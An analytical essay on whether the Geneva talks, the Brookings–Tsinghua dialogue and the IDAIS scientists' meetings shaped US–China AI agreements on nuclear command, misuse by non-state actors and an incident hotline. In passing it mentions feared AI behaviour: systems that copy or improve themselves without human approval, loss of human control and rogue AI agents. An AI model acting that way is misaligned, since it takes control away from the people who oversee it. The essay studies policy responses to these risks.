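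The presidents' sentence mentions only the decision to use nuclear weapons, though the Los Angeles Times describes an accord to keep AI out of their command and control. Either country could still let AI sort through satellite warnings or advise a commander. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's CISS thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, according to AI Safety in China. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Lora Saalman, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, sees signs that both countries are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

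The idea was older than the Geneva talks. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar joint commitment in 2022. China had not, but its 2021 position paper warned that military AI could lead to strategic miscalculation and escalation, according to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026). Before Biden and Xi met at Woodside in November 2023, experts had already named nuclear command as a possible point of agreement. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) reported that the Chinese had shown signs of being receptive. Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, told the site that any agreement with China would be "low-hanging fruit".

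Sullivan later disputed that the statement was low-hanging fruit, writing that nothing is with the Chinese government and that the statement took more than a year to negotiate. The Chinese distrusted American proposals for reducing risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so an agreement with Washington would show that Beijing and Moscow differed. If Sullivan's "more than a year" is accurate, the negotiation had begun by the time of the Woodside summit, six months before the Geneva talks.

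The day before the delegations met in Geneva, Table.Media's *AI dialogue* (2024) reported that the United States was urging China to join a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons. The Americans probably pressed for this at the Geneva talks, among other occasions. Officials reportedly also discussed nuclear war in the hotel. China did not agree to the declaration that day but did so six months later.

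### Who gives Geneva the credit

AI Safety in China writes that the May 2024 dialogue "produced" the nuclear agreement. The White House's account of the Lima meeting offers some support. It presents the leaders' conclusions on AI as building on a "candid and constructive dialogue", and the Americans had used the same two adjectives for the Geneva talks. But that sentence introduces everything the leaders said about AI, including general points about safety and cooperation, not just the nuclear agreement. The White House also had an interest in presenting its only official AI dialogue with China as productive.

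People who negotiated with the Chinese give Geneva less credit. Sullivan, who saw no significant results from Geneva, describes the session separately from the year of negotiation. He says the two sides identified areas of risk there. Nuclear command may have been one of them, in which case Geneva helped a little, but he doesn't say that it was. Center, who co-led the American delegation, did not mention the nuclear statement in the account of the talks that WVIA broadcast. He advised the next negotiators to manage expectations and to test and verify anything China agreed to.

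Sullivan had an early opportunity to credit Geneva but did not. In The White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a transcript of his briefing in Lima, a reporter said that China had refused a few months earlier to sign a text from Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches, and asked how its position had changed. Sullivan replied that he could not speak for China's decision-making. When pressed on the negotiation, he said only that the two countries had not had this agreement at Woodside and now did, and left the reporters "to fill in the gaps".

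China's refusal in Seoul, if the reporter described it correctly, makes it less likely that the Geneva talks settled the matter. A government that had accepted the principle in May would have had less reason to reject it a few months later. But China may have disliked other parts of the Seoul text, or preferred to make the promise directly to an American president. Biden was also about to leave office, and both leaders may have wanted their last meeting to produce an agreement. No Chinese negotiator seems to have explained the decision.

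### The claim for unofficial talks

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams discussed keeping humans in control of nuclear launches before Presidents Biden and Xi did. At a public event in January 2025, Kahl called this one of the dialogue's areas of agreement and said the teams were proud that the presidents had endorsed the principle. He did not say that the presidents got the idea from the dialogue. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation paid for the work, went further, saying the progress on nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary", according to Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025).

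Forrest's explanation fits the dates poorly. The teams published the glossary in August 2024, at least nine months after the governments had begun negotiating and three months after the Americans reportedly urged China to join the declaration. Officials could have seen earlier drafts, but the nuclear sentence contains almost no technical language. The phrase that most needs defining is "human control", and in 2026 Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who took part in the dialogue, was still asking the two governments for a shared definition of it. He worried that they might use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy.

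It is also hard to tell where the idea started. Kahl, who led the American team, had earlier been the Pentagon's under secretary for policy under Biden. He and other former officials could as easily have brought an existing government position into the dialogue as taken a new idea out of it, and the United States had made its own commitment by then.

The dialogue could have had more influence in Beijing. The Tsinghua team sent reports to government departments, and its members could have told officials that the American proposal was sincere, which would have helped if Sullivan is right about Chinese distrust. This is plausible, but nobody has published such a report. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, speaking at the same event as Kahl and Forrest, said that the dialogue had built understanding and trust among the experts but that political tension had limited its progress. Sullivan calls unofficial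 talks valuable but does not connect them with the nuclear statement.

The statement most likely came out of direct negotiation between the two governments, with the Geneva talks as a minor step and the unofficial dialogue as useful preparation. It would probably have come about without the Geneva meeting, since the Americans had other chances to raise the subject, including Blinken's visit to Beijing a few weeks earlier.

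### Terrorists, criminals and the London statement

At first glance, the London scientists seem to have a better claim to have influenced policy. At their April 2026 meeting, they warned about attacks by non-state actors and wrote that the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate the response. On 14 May, less than four weeks after the meeting ended, Lawder reported for Reuters that the two governments would set up a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models.

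| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| By early January | Sullivan names terrorist use of AI as a reason for official talks | Sullivan |
| February | Brookings and Tsinghua teams discuss misuse by non-state groups in Munich | Tsinghua CISS |
| 17–19 April | IDAIS scientists meet in London | Tsinghua University |
| By 11 May | Officials explore reviving talks on an emergency channel | Los Angeles Times |
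| 14 May | Reuters reports the planned protocol | Lawder |
| 27 May | A Tsinghua institute posts the London statement in full | Tsinghua University |

The concern was familiar before the London meeting, and Sullivan's examples had included cyberattacks on infrastructure and new biological weapons, the two subjects the scientists later chose. The London statement may also have become public too late to affect the Beijing summit. Tsinghua University posted the full text almost two weeks after the summit ended, though the organisers may have released it elsewhere first. Participants could have briefed officials privately before then, but no account of the meeting names an official whom they briefed.

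A new AI model, Mythos, explains the timing better. Anthropic announced it in early April, shortly before the scientists gathered. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both Beijing and Washington over the model had prompted the quiet discussions before the summit. Sullivan told the newspaper that the Trump team had lacked interest in an AI dialogue, but that this had "all changed in the past few weeks".

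The scientists were evidently responding to the same advances, since people had also been alarmed by Mythos' ability to find and exploit software flaws. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, a commentary published in Tech Policy Press the week before the summit, called the model a game changer and said the two governments should discuss misuse by "bad actors".

Bessent also had his own reason to care about cyberattacks. As Singer notes, he had warned that AI could be used against American banks on a large scale and had urged the financial industry to prepare, so his concern did not have to come from a scientists' retreat.

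*Five Eyes warn AI cyber risks are rising within months* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in June the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned company boards that AI was changing the risk of attack within months. These agencies have their own intelligence and technical staff. Their warning came too late to explain the Beijing agenda, but it makes a common cause more plausible than a chain of influence starting in London.

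The details also differ. Bessent described a protocol of "best practices" and said that he did not want to stifle innovation. The scientists had asked for legal requirements, not just voluntary promises. Besides trying to keep powerful AI from attackers, they asked governments to modernise old software and develop better defences against disease, because they assumed that some attackers would get hold of it anyway.

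Biological misuse takes up about half of the London statement but is missing from the published accounts of the official agreement. Disagreement between American and Chinese experts does not explain the omission, since Edelman said in a Brookings podcast that Chinese experts were among those who had told him they worried about AI and bioterrorism. He was unsure whether Trump and Xi could discuss something so sensitive. Still, if Bessent's team had taken its agenda from the London statement, the accounts would probably include something from its biological half, such as the screening of synthetic DNA orders.

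In public, the US also emphasized non-state actors more than China did. China's May announcement of the dialogue gave no details of its scope. The Chinese readout in September, as quoted by Lonergan, mentioned jointly preventing the "misuse and abuse of AI" without specifying whose misuse. Chinese experts were more explicit. Two days before the summit began, Xiao named the spread of cyber and biological attack capabilities to non-state actors among the most pressing risks. She had taken part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue since 2019, so her concern can't be credited to the London meeting either.

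The London scientists could still have influenced later talks. They wanted leading AI countries to build their own capacity to test models for dangerous abilities, and in November Bessent hoped to compare testing methods with the Chinese. But Singer had recommended the same subject just before the Beijing summit, and no published source connects Bessent's interest with either proposal.

### The missing red lines

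The scientists' specific proposals are even harder to find in official texts. No known Chinese, American or UN text cites an IDAIS statement or clearly borrows its wording. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American passage on the September 2026 agreement. Neither that passage nor the Lima readout mentions safety cases, registration or a ban on AI systems that copy themselves. The two countries co-sponsored each other's AI resolutions at the UN in 2024, but neither resolution adopts the scientists' list of red lines.

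This result is evidence against direct borrowing, because a ban on systems that improve themselves without human approval would be easy to recognise even without attribution. Someone in government may still have used the statements, since officials rarely cite their sources in short diplomatic texts and Chinese internal documents are closed.

A Chinese official's call for AI "red lines" would be poor evidence that these meetings influenced policy, because Chinese leaders use the phrase for many things. At the Lima meeting, Xi counted Taiwan among four red lines that the United States must not cross. Sun and Jiang use the phrase for limits on AI in nuclear systems, a subject that the IDAIS statements leave out.

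Official language has moved somewhat closer to the scientists' worries about losing control of AI. China insisted in its September 2026 readout that AI "must be kept under human control". Arab48 (2026), an Arabic-language news site, reports that Bessent named rogue AI agents as one of the risks the two sides had discussed. The scientists may have helped change Chinese officials' minds since the Geneva talks, but the shift may also be a response to AI agents becoming far more capable. Lonergan compares the Chinese sentence to the 2024 nuclear statement, which matches it more closely than anything from IDAIS does.

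The scientists in Venice called for emergency preparedness, which has a more promising match in the incident channel. But Xi and Wang already seemed to want an emergency channel at Woodside, ten months before the Venice meeting. Governments have also used hotlines since the Cold War, so officials could have thought of one without AI scientists.

Timing also weakens the case that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue influenced policy. Jiang proposed a military hotline for AI incidents in recommendations that he and Melanie Sisson of Brookings published shortly before the September summit. But a senior American official had told reporters in May that the White House was looking to create a channel for AI, so the published proposal came too late to be the source. Members of the dialogue may have suggested it privately before then.

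The agreement includes only one part of the Venice plan, the hotline, which diplomats already knew how to set up. The governments have not announced agreed warning signs that would trigger action, or an international body to bring national authorities together.

### Influence through people

The best evidence of the scientists' influence involves another publication, the International AI Safety Report. Before the Beijing summit, analysts at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent Chinese foreign policy think tank, cited it to show how quickly AI was advancing, according to AI Safety in China. Bengio chairs the report, and Russell, Yao and Zhang have contributed to it. These four are the IDAIS conveners, but the analysts could have read the report without any IDAIS meeting.

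AI Safety in China says that such expert views help shape the Chinese debate without representing government policy. That seems a fair description of the scientists' achievements so far. Some Chinese research has also moved towards their concerns. Singer reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a partner in the 2025 IDAIS meeting, developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to his company's. The laboratory's researchers may have learned something from IDAIS, or they may have joined because they already worked on these risks.

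Influence is easier to attribute to a person or an organiser than to a place, because a person's or organiser's ideas can be traced from one document to another. If a sentence from a Safe AI Forum draft turned up in a government's proposal, the forum would deserve some credit wherever the scientists had met.

The Brookings and Tsinghua organisers have a better claim than the Safe AI Forum to have influenced policy on nuclear weapons, since they decided to discuss AI and national security five years before the Lima meeting. Their teams met in several third countries and, for a period, online, so a principle they agreed on is hard to credit to one host.

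### Why the place is the hardest cause to show

A venue can affect policy by making an influential meeting possible, but only if the meeting depended on the venue and the policy depended on the meeting. To use invented figures, suppose there was a 30% chance that the nuclear statement would have failed without the Geneva talks, and a 10% chance that the talks would not have happened in any other city. If the two chances are independent, there was only a 3% chance that the statement depended on Geneva as a venue. Because both conditions must hold, the case that a host influenced policy in this way can never be stronger than the case that the meeting did.

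A venue could also change what delegates say, but no participant in the 2024 talks has described such a change, for example a subject that delegates raised only because they were in Geneva. If there had been one, somebody should be able to identify it.

The presidents made their nuclear statement in Lima because both were attending the APEC summit there, and nobody credits the Peruvian government with the result. The two delegations treated Xi, not Peru, as the host of their meeting. Biden went to Xi's hotel, and Sullivan told reporters that the leaders took turns hosting, since Xi had hosted in Bali, also in a third country, and Biden had hosted at Woodside. If the location of an agreement gave a country influence over policy, Peru would have a stronger claim to the nuclear statement than Switzerland.
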